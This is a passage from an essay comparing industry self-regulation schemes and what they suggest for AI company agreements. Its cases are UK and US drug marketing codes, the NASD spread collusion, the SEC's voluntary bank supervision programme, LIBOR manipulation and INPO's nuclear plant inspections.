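In March 2023 the ABPI suspended the drug company Novo Nordisk from membership for two years. The company had sponsored a course that trained health professionals to set up weight-loss services. The PMCPA found the course "clearly linked" to the promotion of the company's weight-loss drug Saxenda, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*. The ABPI said this was only the eighth time in 40 years that its board had imposed such a significant sanction.

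Novo Nordisk lost its place on the ABPI's board and in its working groups, and its access to ABPI briefings. It also had to send the board a progress report every quarter and undergo two more audits. The Royal College of Physicians ended its partnership with the company and returned outstanding grants, as RCP's *Novo Nordisk ABPI suspension* reports. But Novo Nordisk could still sell all its medicines, and it launched a much more important weight-loss drug, Wegovy, in Britain that September.

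Just over a year after the suspension, Novo Nordisk received a public reprimand for failing to disclose about £7.8 million in payments (pharmaphorum's *Four drugmakers found to have breached ABPI code*). Further investigation of the original case had revealed the omission. The ABPI readmitted the company in March 2025 after what it called extensive audits, but the details of those audits are confidential, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group after ‘sustained improvements’*. The public therefore cannot check whether Novo Nordisk has improved, even though the details of its breaches are published.

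A company can also leave while its case is still open. The PMCPA's panel found 13 breaches by Theramex, which for several years had failed to keep the prescribing information for its hormone treatments up to date. In May 2025 the company admitted "deeper deficiencies" in its procedures, and the appeal board asked it to return for a meeting with the results of an outside audit. Theramex left the scheme in January 2026, shortly before that meeting. The appeal board could do little except reprimand it and require an audit if it ever wanted to rejoin (PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Theramex HQ UK Ltd* (2026)). A spokesperson said the company had resolved the problems by April 2025 (Fierce Pharma's *Theramex exits self-regulatory body after ‘systemic’ compliance failures*).

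Theramex avoided the industry's sanctions but remained subject to the law, because the MHRA took over full responsibility for regulating how it promotes its drugs. The appeal board complained that this had delayed oversight. Theramex still has a regulator, though, whereas the September AI accord names nobody to take over if a signatory leaves.

The most serious recent case concerns Sanofi and RSV, a virus that can cause dangerous lung infections in babies. Sanofi sells Beyfortus, an antibody treatment for infants, while Britain's national programme uses a Pfizer vaccine. In articles and social media posts, Sanofi made unfavourable comparisons with the British programme, based on what the appeal board called "thoroughly misleading data". Pfizer complained, and the panel found 21 breaches in one case and 11 in a related one. The appeal board also criticised Sanofi for withholding information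 from Pfizer in their private talks and for how it dealt with the PMCPA.

The PMCPA published the reprimand in July 2026. Sanofi's new managers accepted that the breaches were serious and said an outside audit was about to begin. The appeal board decided not to order its own audit at that stage and told the company to return in October with the outside auditor's report (PMCPA's *Public reprimand for Sanofi*). In the same week that the reprimand was published, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a letter objecting to Sanofi emails about Beyfortus (Fierce Pharma's *FDA calls out Sanofi emails for giving 'misleading impression' of Beyfortus use*). Such a letter imposes no fine either, but the FDA can follow it with legal action.

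### The American code and the federal settlements

American law controls more of drug promotion directly. The FDA regulates advertising to doctors, and a federal statute makes it a crime to pay a doctor for prescribing drugs that a government health programme buys. The industry's own code covers meals, gifts, consulting fees and similar dealings with health professionals, many of which are legal.

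The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the large research-based companies, adopted the code in April 2002, and it took effect that July (Labson, *The PhRMA Code*, 2003). PhRMA approved a stricter version in 2008, which took effect in January 2009 (Ropes & Gray, *PhRMA Adopts Revised Marketing Code*, 2008). This version banned small gifts such as pens and mugs with a drug's name on them. PhRMA still calls the code "voluntary" in the text that took effect in January 2022.

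PhRMA has no panel to rule on complaints and doesn't charge companies for breaches. According to U.S. Pharmacist's *Drug Marketing to Change*, loopholes and exceptions "practically wiped out" the effect of the first version of PhRMA's code on marketing. Public authorities gave the code some of the force it lacked. In 2003, federal guidance treated it as a minimum standard for the industry (Dorfman, 2009, *The 2009 Revision to the PhRMA Code on Interactions with Healthcare Professionals*). California later required drug companies to adopt compliance programmes that follow the code.

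The code did not prevent major misconduct. In September 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle accusations that it had promoted four drugs for unapproved uses and paid kickbacks to doctors. A subsidiary pleaded guilty over one of the drugs, the painkiller Bextra. Pfizer had sold Bextra until 2005, which means much of this promotion took place while the first code was in force. GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion in 2012, though some of its misconduct predated the code. The American code can fairly be criticized over the kickbacks, but the FDA was responsible for the rules on unapproved uses.

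These sums are far larger than the British and Swedish charges. Zetterqvist and colleagues report that the Justice Department recovered nearly $10.5 billion from January 2009 to September 2012 in whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. They put this at 0.8 percent of American prescription drug sales, more than 150 times the British rate. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the act also covers hospitals, defence contractors and others, and Zetterqvist and colleagues don't specify how much drug companies paid. Even if drug companies paid only a third of the total, the American rate would be about 50 times the British one.

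The act also helps the government find out about fraud, because whistleblowers can receive up to 30 percent of what it recovers. Six whistleblowers shared more than $102 million from the Pfizer settlement. A British employee who reports a breach to the PMCPA gets no payment, and the panel rules only on what the complainant and the company submit. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Researchers call for UK to adopt US-style sanctions for off-label drug promotions* (2016) reports that researchers who studied British cases of promotion for unapproved uses recommended American-style government investigations and more protection and incentives for whistleblowers.

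Even the American penalties may have been too small. Pfizer's settlement was worth less than three weeks of its 2008 sales, and another of its subsidiaries had already paid $430 million in 2004 over the promotion of a different drug, Neurontin.

### Publishing payments to doctors

Congress took a different approach to payments in the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, which requires drug and device companies to report most of what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. A public database has listed the payments by recipient since 2014, and the government can fine companies that fail to report. The act doesn't ban the payments or let a doctor opt out of the list.

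Researchers can compare payments with prescriptions only because the database names doctors. Colette DeJong and colleagues did so in 2016 and found that doctors who had accepted even one sponsored meal, typically worth less than $20, prescribed more of the promoted drug. Sales representatives may have bought lunch for doctors who already liked the drug, so this does not prove that the meals changed what the doctors prescribed.

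Britain relies on the industry's own database, Disclosure UK, which began publishing in 2016. Companies reported £929.6 million in payments for 2025, up from £813.3 million for 2024, according to ABPI's *Package deals in the pharmaceutical industry and Disclosure UK data*. About 70 percent was for research and development, which companies report as a total without naming recipients.

The rest of the database has gaps too, because companies have usually asked doctors for permission to publish their names. Suppose a company pays nine doctors £500 each and a tenth £40,000, and the tenth refuses. The database then shows nine names and an anonymous £40,000. A patient who searches for the tenth doctor finds nothing, just as if the company had never paid. Doctors with large or embarrassing payments have the most reason to refuse, so the missing names are probably not a random sample.

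Some companies now publish names without asking for consent, relying on a different ground in data protection law. That closes the gap in their own disclosures, but each company still decides whether to do it. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, British ministers can make disclosure compulsory.

### What exact rules achieved without heavy penalties

The British code has exposed far more misconduct than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, even after that program brought in outside auditors, because the PMCPA names companies and publishes its reasons. Rivals also have the knowledge and motive to check each other's claims, as Pfizer did with Sanofi's. After Zetterqvist and colleagues published their study, the European industry defended self-regulation, saying that its transparency "continues to drive best practice" (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies often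 violate drug advertising codes, study finds* (2015)).

The financial penalty is still small compared with what a successful campaign can earn. Among complaints received in 2024, the PMCPA found a breach in 69 of 119 cases, with an average of 3.5 matters in breach per case. At £5,000 a matter, a member that accepted such a ruling would pay about £17,500. If a misleading campaign brought in £500,000 of extra profit, the company would keep most of it even if it were certain to be caught.

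Swedish-style monitoring would not be enough without larger penalties. It would make a fine more likely, but the company would still profit from the campaign.

Bad publicity could make up the difference, and the PMCPA has called it the main sanction. A doctor who reads that a company lied about one drug may distrust its claims about its other drugs. But Zetterqvist and colleagues did not measure whether rulings reduced a company's sales, so the size of this effect is unknown.

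Rulings also often come so late that the campaign may already be over. Complaints from 2024 took an average of 52 weeks to complete, although those from 2025 that were finished by the following June took an average of 34 (PMCPA, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The PMCPA required no corrective statements for complaints from 2022 to 2024, so doctors who saw a false claim may never have seen it corrected.

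Many of the same companies are still breaking the code. Of the seven with more than ten serious breaches between 2004 and 2012, five (AstraZeneca, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk and Pfizer) broke Clause 2 again in cases that began with complaints in 2024. Large companies promote more drugs and attract more complaints, so they would appear more often on such a list even if they were no worse than others. But they had decades of published rulings to learn from, so they are unlikely to have broken the rules out of ignorance.

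Exact wording and a working complaints body make it possible to settle whether a company has broken a promise, which nobody could do in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. They do much less to stop a company that expects to profit from breaking it. A £5,000 charge would not delay the release of a frontier model, so an AI agreement that copied the British code would need charges large enough to outweigh the gain from an early or poorly tested release.

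## Finance: three kinds of self-regulation and how each failed or lasted

The British drug industry's complaints body can charge a company a few thousand pounds for a breach. The American securities industry's regulator, also a private body, can fine a firm millions of dollars or expel it, which bars it from trading with the public. Yet in the early 1990s the regulator ignored signs that its most powerful members were keeping investors' costs artificially high.

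Two other arrangements in finance had much weaker formal backing. From 2004 to 2008, five investment banks voluntarily accepted supervision by a government agency that had no explicit power over their parent companies. Until 2013, a British bankers' association ran LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark used in contracts worth at least $300 trillion, and no regulator was responsible for it.

### A private regulator under a public one

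The Maloney Act (1938) let American securities dealers form associations to regulate their members, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The dealers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year. NASD could write rules, inspect members, and fine, suspend or expel them. The act also built in industry influence by requiring NASD's rules to give members fair representation in choosing its officers.

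Membership in the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was voluntary at first. Members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive, and in 1983 Congress required nearly all dealers who trade with the public to join. The NASD became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA is a private corporation that receives no government funding and is the only association of its kind, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

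In a report on how badly the NASD had failed, the SEC (1996) gave the usual reasons for this kind of self-regulation. Industry members know the business, can respond quickly, save the government money, and can hold one another to higher ethical standards than the law requires.

### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, most American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD owned, competing dealers called market makers each posted a bid, at which they would buy a share, and a higher ask, at which they would sell one. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, known as the inside spread, is a cost to investors.

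The average Nasdaq stock had eleven market makers, so prices ending in odd eighths, such as $20⅛, should have been about as common as those ending in even eighths, such as $20¼. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that odd eighths were almost absent for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, so the inside spread on those stocks was at least 25 cents.

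Suppose the best bid for a stock is $20 and the best ask is $20.25. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and sells them before the price moves pays $20,250, gets back $20,000 and loses $250. If one dealer had offered to sell at $20.125, the loss would have been $125, so the extra eighth of a dollar in the spread costs the investor $125, or 6.25 cents a share on each of the two trades. About 74 billion shares changed hands on Nasdaq in 1994. If investors paid the extra 6.25 cents on only a tenth of them, they paid about $460 million that year.

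SEC investigators reviewed thousands of hours of recorded calls between traders and found an unwritten rule. Dealers who kept their own bids and asks in a stock at least 75 cents apart were supposed to quote only in even eighths of a dollar. More than 80 percent of the American stocks in Nasdaq's main tier fitted this pattern.

Dealers cared about one another's prices because they usually filled their own customers' orders at the best posted price, even if another dealer had posted it. If one dealer cut its ask by an eighth, all the others had to sell to their customers for an eighth less. Traders who broke the rule got angry phone calls, and some dealers refused to do business with them. One trader testified that he had given in to such calls as a junior trader because he "wanted to be accepted". Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found an express agreement among all the dealers,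 but the dealers kept this unwritten rule far more reliably than they kept some of the NASD's written ones.

*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) offers an innocent explanation. Many brokers sent their orders to a favourite dealer who promised to match the best posted price. A dealer who improved its price would win little extra business, so it had little reason to quote odd eighths.

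This may explain part of the pattern, but not the phone calls. It also fits poorly with how the dealers behaved on Instinet, a private and anonymous trading system, where they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. About 85 percent of their prices there were better than the best public price on Nasdaq. Those prices did not change what dealers had to offer their ordinary customers.

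The dealers' behaviour also changed suddenly. At a meeting on 24 May 1994, NASD officials urged market makers to narrow their spreads, and two days later newspapers began to report Christie and Schultz's findings. Christie, Harris and Schultz found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half. The meeting, the publicity or the fear of lawsuits could have caused this. The cost of dealing in Microsoft shares had not halved overnight, so the old spreads had not been necessary.

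### What the association knew

The NASD had known about the practice for at least four years. At a June 1990 meeting, members of its trading committee described the rule as an "ethic" and said anyone who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls. The committee decided that this was an internal matter for a traders' trade association. In 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's top managers a memo recommending that they protect dealers from harassment for competing on price, but the managers did not investigate.

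After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit the findings. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication of the results for $1,000.

The NASD was lenient with market makers in other ways too. Dealers must honour the prices they post, but from 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought only six formal cases for failing to do so against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, which included most of the largest firms. It brought 13 such cases in 1995, after the SEC had started asking questions. Meanwhile, it devoted substantial resources to pursuing small firms that annoyed the market makers by trading rapidly through an automated system.

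The NASD's leadership helps explain this. Member firms always had a majority on its board, and local committees of industry members both decided whether to bring disciplinary cases and judged them. This fits capture theory closely, except that the industry had run the regulator from the start and so did not have to capture it.

### How the SEC reformed it

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD paid no fine but committed to spending $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the stock market, hired legally trained officers to run hearings, and took the decision to prosecute away from the industry committees.

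The SEC also changed the market itself with rules that took effect in 1997. Dealers had to show the public any better price that a customer wanted to offer, as well as any better price they themselves posted on systems like Instinet, unless the system made it public for them. Later research by Christie, Schultz and others found that spreads fell by roughly 30 percent. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used odd price steps more when they could quote anonymously, so some of the old habits may have survived.

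Investors sued the dealers, who settled for about $1 billion. The NASD's own disciplinary system had never threatened them with anything close to that.

FINRA still has the power to end a firm's business, but courts have begun to question how it uses that power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. In June 2026 another appeals court held that FINRA could discipline a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026)).

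FINRA also wants to give industry representatives a majority on its board again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The proposal would undo one of the main reforms of 1996, though one of the old conflicts would not return, because the NASD sold Nasdaq years ago.

### Five investment banks that chose to be supervised

In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which let the agency oversee entire investment banking groups instead of only their brokerages. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined. No law required them to join, just as no law requires AI companies to let a federal institute test their models.

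The banks had two reasons to volunteer. Under a European Union directive, a financial group risked restrictions on its European business if it had no home supervisor for the whole group, and the SEC could now fill that role. The programme also let each bank's brokerage use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed. Capital absorbs losses, and a bank that needs less of it can make more investments with the same money.

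In return, the parent company had to report its capital, keep enough cash and saleable assets to survive a year without unsecured loans, and open its books to inspectors. But no law required an investment bank's parent to measure its capital or keep such a reserve for the whole group, as the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, pointed out in May 2008.

The SEC was also short of staff. About 13 people monitored the five banks, which together held some $4 trillion in assets by the end of 2007, and another seven carried out inspections. The division that took over the inspections in March 2007 had not completed one by mid-September 2008.

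### What the inspector general found at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a report by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that SEC staff had known that the bank's growing concentration of mortgage securities exceeded its internal limits, but had made no effort to reduce it. They also knew that the bank's risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. The SEC had approved four of the five banks in the programme, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them.

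Yet Bear Stearns had met the programme's requirements throughout. It reported capital above the benchmark of 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets. But it had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3 percent in their value would have wiped out the shareholders.

A hypothetical bank shows how both figures can be true. It has $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital, a ratio of 33 to 1. If the risk weights treat government bonds as almost riskless and many other assets as fairly safe, they might reduce the $330 billion to $90 billion. The bank's capital is then 11 percent of its weighted assets, which meets the capital requirement. But the weights will be too low if nobody expects house prices to fall nationwide.

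The test for cash had a similar flaw, because the SEC assumed that a bank in trouble could still borrow against good collateral. In early March 2008, Bear Stearns had $21 billion of cash and easily saleable assets, more than the required $5 billion, but within days lenders refused to lend to it even against safe securities.

The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It objected that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers and that their outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff. It also argued that it had applied accepted international standards conservatively, but that these were like a ten-foot levee facing a fifteen-foot storm surge. The inspector general did not claim to have shown that poor oversight caused the collapse. But the division's defence doesn't explain why staff who saw the mortgage problem did so little about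 it.

### Whether the 2004 rule let the banks borrow more

Many accounts of the financial crisis blame the SEC for removing a limit on borrowing. Lee Pickard, who once ran the SEC division responsible, argued in August 2008 that the 2004 rule had removed a cap that kept the debt of the banks' brokerages to about 12 times their capital. The New York Times made a similar case that October.

The SEC's staff replied that the cap had not applied to these brokerages. Since 1975, brokerages had been able to choose a different test, which required capital equal to at least 2 percent of what their customers owed them, and the big ones had chosen it. The inspector general also described the two tests as alternatives under the old rules. The 33 to 1 ratio was also for Bear Stearns' whole group, and the SEC had never limited the parent company's borrowing. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office,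 which audits federal agencies for Congress, published figures showing that some of the big investment banks had more debt relative to their capital in 1998 than in 2006.

The SEC's staff have the better argument about the cap, but that does not entirely clear the programme. The SEC had expected the new models to reduce the deductions that brokerages made from their capital for risky assets by about 40 percent on average, which would let them do more with the same money. The banks' borrowing did rise after 2004, though so did borrowing at many other lenders. The clearest fault is that the SEC could now see the whole group's finances but set no limit on its borrowing, although banking regulators had one for commercial banks.

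### Cox's verdict

Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008. By then Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw at any time had weakened the programme's mandate.

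This conclusion was convenient for Cox, whose agency had missed many warnings. Leaving was also harder than he implied, since a bank that left would have needed another supervisor that the Europeans accepted. Compulsory supervision wasn't enough for Citigroup, which was under the Federal Reserve and still needed $45 billion of government capital. Explicit legal power would have let the SEC order Bear Stearns to sell mortgages or raise money, but the agency's staff would have had to be willing to use it.

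### LIBOR and the honest guess

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what big banks paid to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association launched it in 1986. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The association discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. It did this for ten currencies and 15 lengths of loan. Payments were tied to the result on millions of mortgages, company loans and derivatives (contracts whose payments depend on a price or rate).

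Discarding the extremes limits the damage a lying bank can do but doesn't prevent it. Suppose 16 banks' honest estimates run from 5.00 to 5.15 percent in steps of 0.01, but the bank at 5.11 submits 4.90.

| | Estimates that count | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| All banks honest | 5.04 to 5.11 | 5.075 percent |
| One bank submits 4.90 instead of 5.11 | 5.03 to 5.10 | 5.065 percent |

The association throws out the false figure, but the rate still falls by 0.01 of a percentage point, because the lie pushes an honest 5.03 into the average in place of 5.11. A trader at that bank who owes LIBOR on $10 billion for three months saves $250,000, and the other party to the contract loses the same amount. If the bank at 5.10 joins in, the rate drops by another 0.01. Any bank could pull the rate down by itself unless its honest figure was already among the four lowest.

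Traders made use of this. Between 2005 and 2009, Barclays traders made at least 173 requests for the bank's staff to alter the dollar rates they submitted. Publicity had helped to expose the Nasdaq dealers, but during the financial crisis it gave the LIBOR banks a reason to lie. The association published each bank's estimate immediately, and a high one suggested that other banks considered it risky, so Barclays also submitted low figures.

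The association had no good way to catch them, because the banks were estimating what they could have paid to borrow, and there was no transaction record to check an estimate against. The Wall Street Journal questioned the figures in April 2008, and the association reviewed its procedures that year but kept the basic method. Public officials did little better. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) later found 26 communications in its own files from the crisis years that referred directly to banks submitting low rates.

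### The settlements and the new law

In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million to British and American authorities, and its chief executive, Bob Diamond, resigned within a week. UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion that December. Submitting LIBOR rates was not a regulated activity in Britain, so the FSA punished Barclays under its general principles, one of which requires firms to observe "proper standards of market conduct". That wording is as loose as anything in the White House accord, but the principle worked because the FSA had the authority to decide what it meant and to fine a bank for breaking it.

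Criminal cases were harder, because prosecutors had to prove that an estimate was false. In 2022 an American appeals court threw out the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because the government had not shown that the bank would have been unable to borrow at the rates it submitted. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader who had spent more than five years in prison. It held that the jury should have decided whether a submission was a genuine answer to the LIBOR question, and that the trial judge had wrongly decided part of this for them. The court also thought there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted him.

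The British government had asked Martin Wheatley, a senior official at the FSA, to review the benchmark. In September 2012 he recommended that regulators supervise both the body that ran LIBOR and the banks that submitted rates, that banks back their estimates with records of real transactions, and that the association hand LIBOR to someone else. He also proposed dropping the currencies and loan lengths that banks rarely used, and waiting three months before publishing each bank's estimate, so that a bank in trouble would have less reason to understate its borrowing rate.

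Parliament quickly changed the law. From April 2013, anyone running LIBOR or submitting rates to it needed authorisation from a regulator, and manipulating the benchmark with false statements became a specific crime. A subsidiary of Intercontinental Exchange, which owns stock and derivatives exchanges, took over running LIBOR in 2014.

The new rules made it harder to lie, but banks still had little evidence on which to base their estimates because they had largely stopped lending to one another without collateral. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, revealed that the panel banks had made only 15 suitable loans in 2016 for one version of LIBOR, which they were still estimating every working day. He announced that the regulator would stop pressing banks to take part after 2021. The main dollar rates ended in June 2023, and markets moved to benchmarks based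 on large numbers of actual loans.

### Power, exit and verification

| | NASD before 1996 | SEC programme, 2004–2008 | LIBOR before 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Could fine and expel; the SEC could discipline the NASD itself | No explicit power over parent companies | None specific to LIBOR |
| Exit | A firm had to stop trading with the public | Allowed at any time, but a bank then needed another supervisor for Europe | A bank could leave the panel |
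| Verification | Its own inspectors, but industry committees decided on cases | About 20 staff, relying heavily on the banks' own figures | Almost none |
| Outcome | Reformed, and still operating as FINRA | Closed after all five banks had failed, been sold or changed supervisor | Put under statutory regulation, then replaced |

The NASD had the most power of the three and still failed for years, so power alone does not prevent failure. But the SEC could then order changes to the NASD, and the dealers could not escape them by resigning. In the other two cases, nobody could make similar changes without new legislation, and by the time Cox asked Congress for it, the investment banks were collapsing.

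Outsiders exposed the Nasdaq dealers because they had data that the dealers did not control. Christie and Schultz needed only a record of publicly displayed prices. Outsiders could also read every LIBOR estimate, but they had few real loans to compare the estimates with. The strongest evidence came from messages that investigators forced the banks to hand over. Publishing AI companies' own safety assessments would have the same limit unless outsiders could rerun the tests.

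## Nuclear power: inspection by fellow operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in 1979, inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. It can't fine a company or close a plant, so it has less formal power than the securities dealers' association had. Yet defenders of self-regulation cite it more often than any other case. The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an extraordinary transformation in how utilities ran their plants.

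### Why the utilities acted together

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that a valve had stuck in much the same way 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

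The commission wanted the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside a reformed regulator. The utilities had announced INPO before the commission reported, although Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the commission with the idea.

The operators had good reason to hurry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, and public opposition hurt well-run plants along with bad ones. This is the "shared fate" argument that gave Rees's book its title. Chemical makers felt similar pressure when they adopted Responsible Care, but unlike that programme, INPO sent inspectors into plants from the start.

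A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

In 1979, the fear of new regulation was probably a stronger motive than money. Devanney, a commentator who thinks INPO far more effective than the NRC, puts more weight on money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, which he calls a "suicide pact". But the most an owner could owe in 1979 was $5 million per reactor. Congress raised the figure to $63 million in 1988.

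### How INPO inspects a plant

A team of INPO staff and experts on loan from other utilities visits each plant about every two years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that some 13,000 experts had taken part by the time it was published. Each team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's performance objectives, and presents the results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. According to Rees, INPO's president shows the chief executives one another's grades at a yearly conference.

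Trout explains that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but a utility would struggle to run a plant without it.

The standards can be very loose. One objective asked managers to monitor and assess a plant's activities so as to improve performance "in all aspects of nuclear plant operation". INPO's evaluators made this specific by spending days in a plant and reporting what they found wrong. At Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, for example, they found that supervisors were not watching the operators closely enough. This finding is in INPO's file on the plant, which the chief operating officer of its owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

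### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO found performance declining at Peach Bottom. It told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that managers at many levels were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent a special letter about it.

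In March 1986 operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Pate met Everett and Austin privately and complained that the company had not taught its operators about similar mistakes at other plants. The NRC issued a critical report of its own in June. Philadelphia Electric produced an improvement plan and then a more comprehensive one. In the autumn INPO raised the grade to 4.

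Around the same time, the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. They told management about misconduct by the operators, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that the NRC had confirmed that operators slept on duty and at times left the control room area unattended. In the company's own interviews, staff described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

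INPO had correctly warned about the plant's management for more than two years, but the problem had not been fixed. Its evaluators don't seem to have discovered the sleeping, and the last grade they gave the plant before the shutdown was better than the previous one.

INPO had much more influence once the reactors had been shut down. Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant's staff and gave the NRC the impression that head office was sound. In August 1987 INPO told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might win the NRC's approval, but its improvements were "not likely to be sustained" because head office had not changed. INPO's next evaluation rated the plant 5 again. Everett asked the inspectors, in effect, why they were reporting all these problems when he had just reorganised.

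On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the board committee that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He added that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at head office accountable. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January. Austin and Everett left the company within months.

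Trout writes that INPO orchestrated their removal by leaking damning information to the NRC. But the correspondence shows that Pate asked for the disclosure in writing and Austin made it himself. The company could hardly refuse, though, while it needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactors. The NRC concluded in an assessment that Philadelphia Electric responded fully only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". It also fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). One reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

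### Fewer shutdowns, and who deserves the credit

Reactors shut down automatically when equipment fails or an operator's mistake takes them outside safe limits, so fewer automatic shutdowns suggest a better-run plant. INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that the typical American plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now usually had none. The commission was considering INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

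INPO probably deserves some of the credit. A 1998 MIT modeling study, cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemical companies.

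Other things changed over the same years. The NRC demanded better training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and later introduced annual reviews by senior managers and a "watch list" of problem plants, according to an NRC history. Many reactors were also new in 1980, and new plants tend to shut down more often while their operators learn to run them. Japanese reactors already had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 1980s without an equivalent of INPO, so such a body was not the only way to keep shutdowns low.

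Utilities also had a financial reason to want fewer shutdowns. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million, so a plant that went from seven a year to none would save $70 million a year. Much of INPO's work was showing owners how to prevent losses they already wanted to avoid, as Responsible Care seems to have done with accidents. That is easier than making a company spend money on a danger that may never materialise.

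### Hidden grades and Davis-Besse

INPO keeps the grades it gives plants confidential, so researchers can't check whether plants improve faster after a bad one. Ellis lists confidentiality among the reasons INPO can hold plants to account, along with tough language, industry pressure and insurance rates. The argument for confidentiality is that people speak more frankly to inspectors when their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

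The drawback is that people outside the industry, even those living beside a plant, can't find out whether INPO rated it a 1 or a 5. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO safety reports that a public-interest group had requested. The Peach Bottom letter is public because it ended up in the NRC's files.

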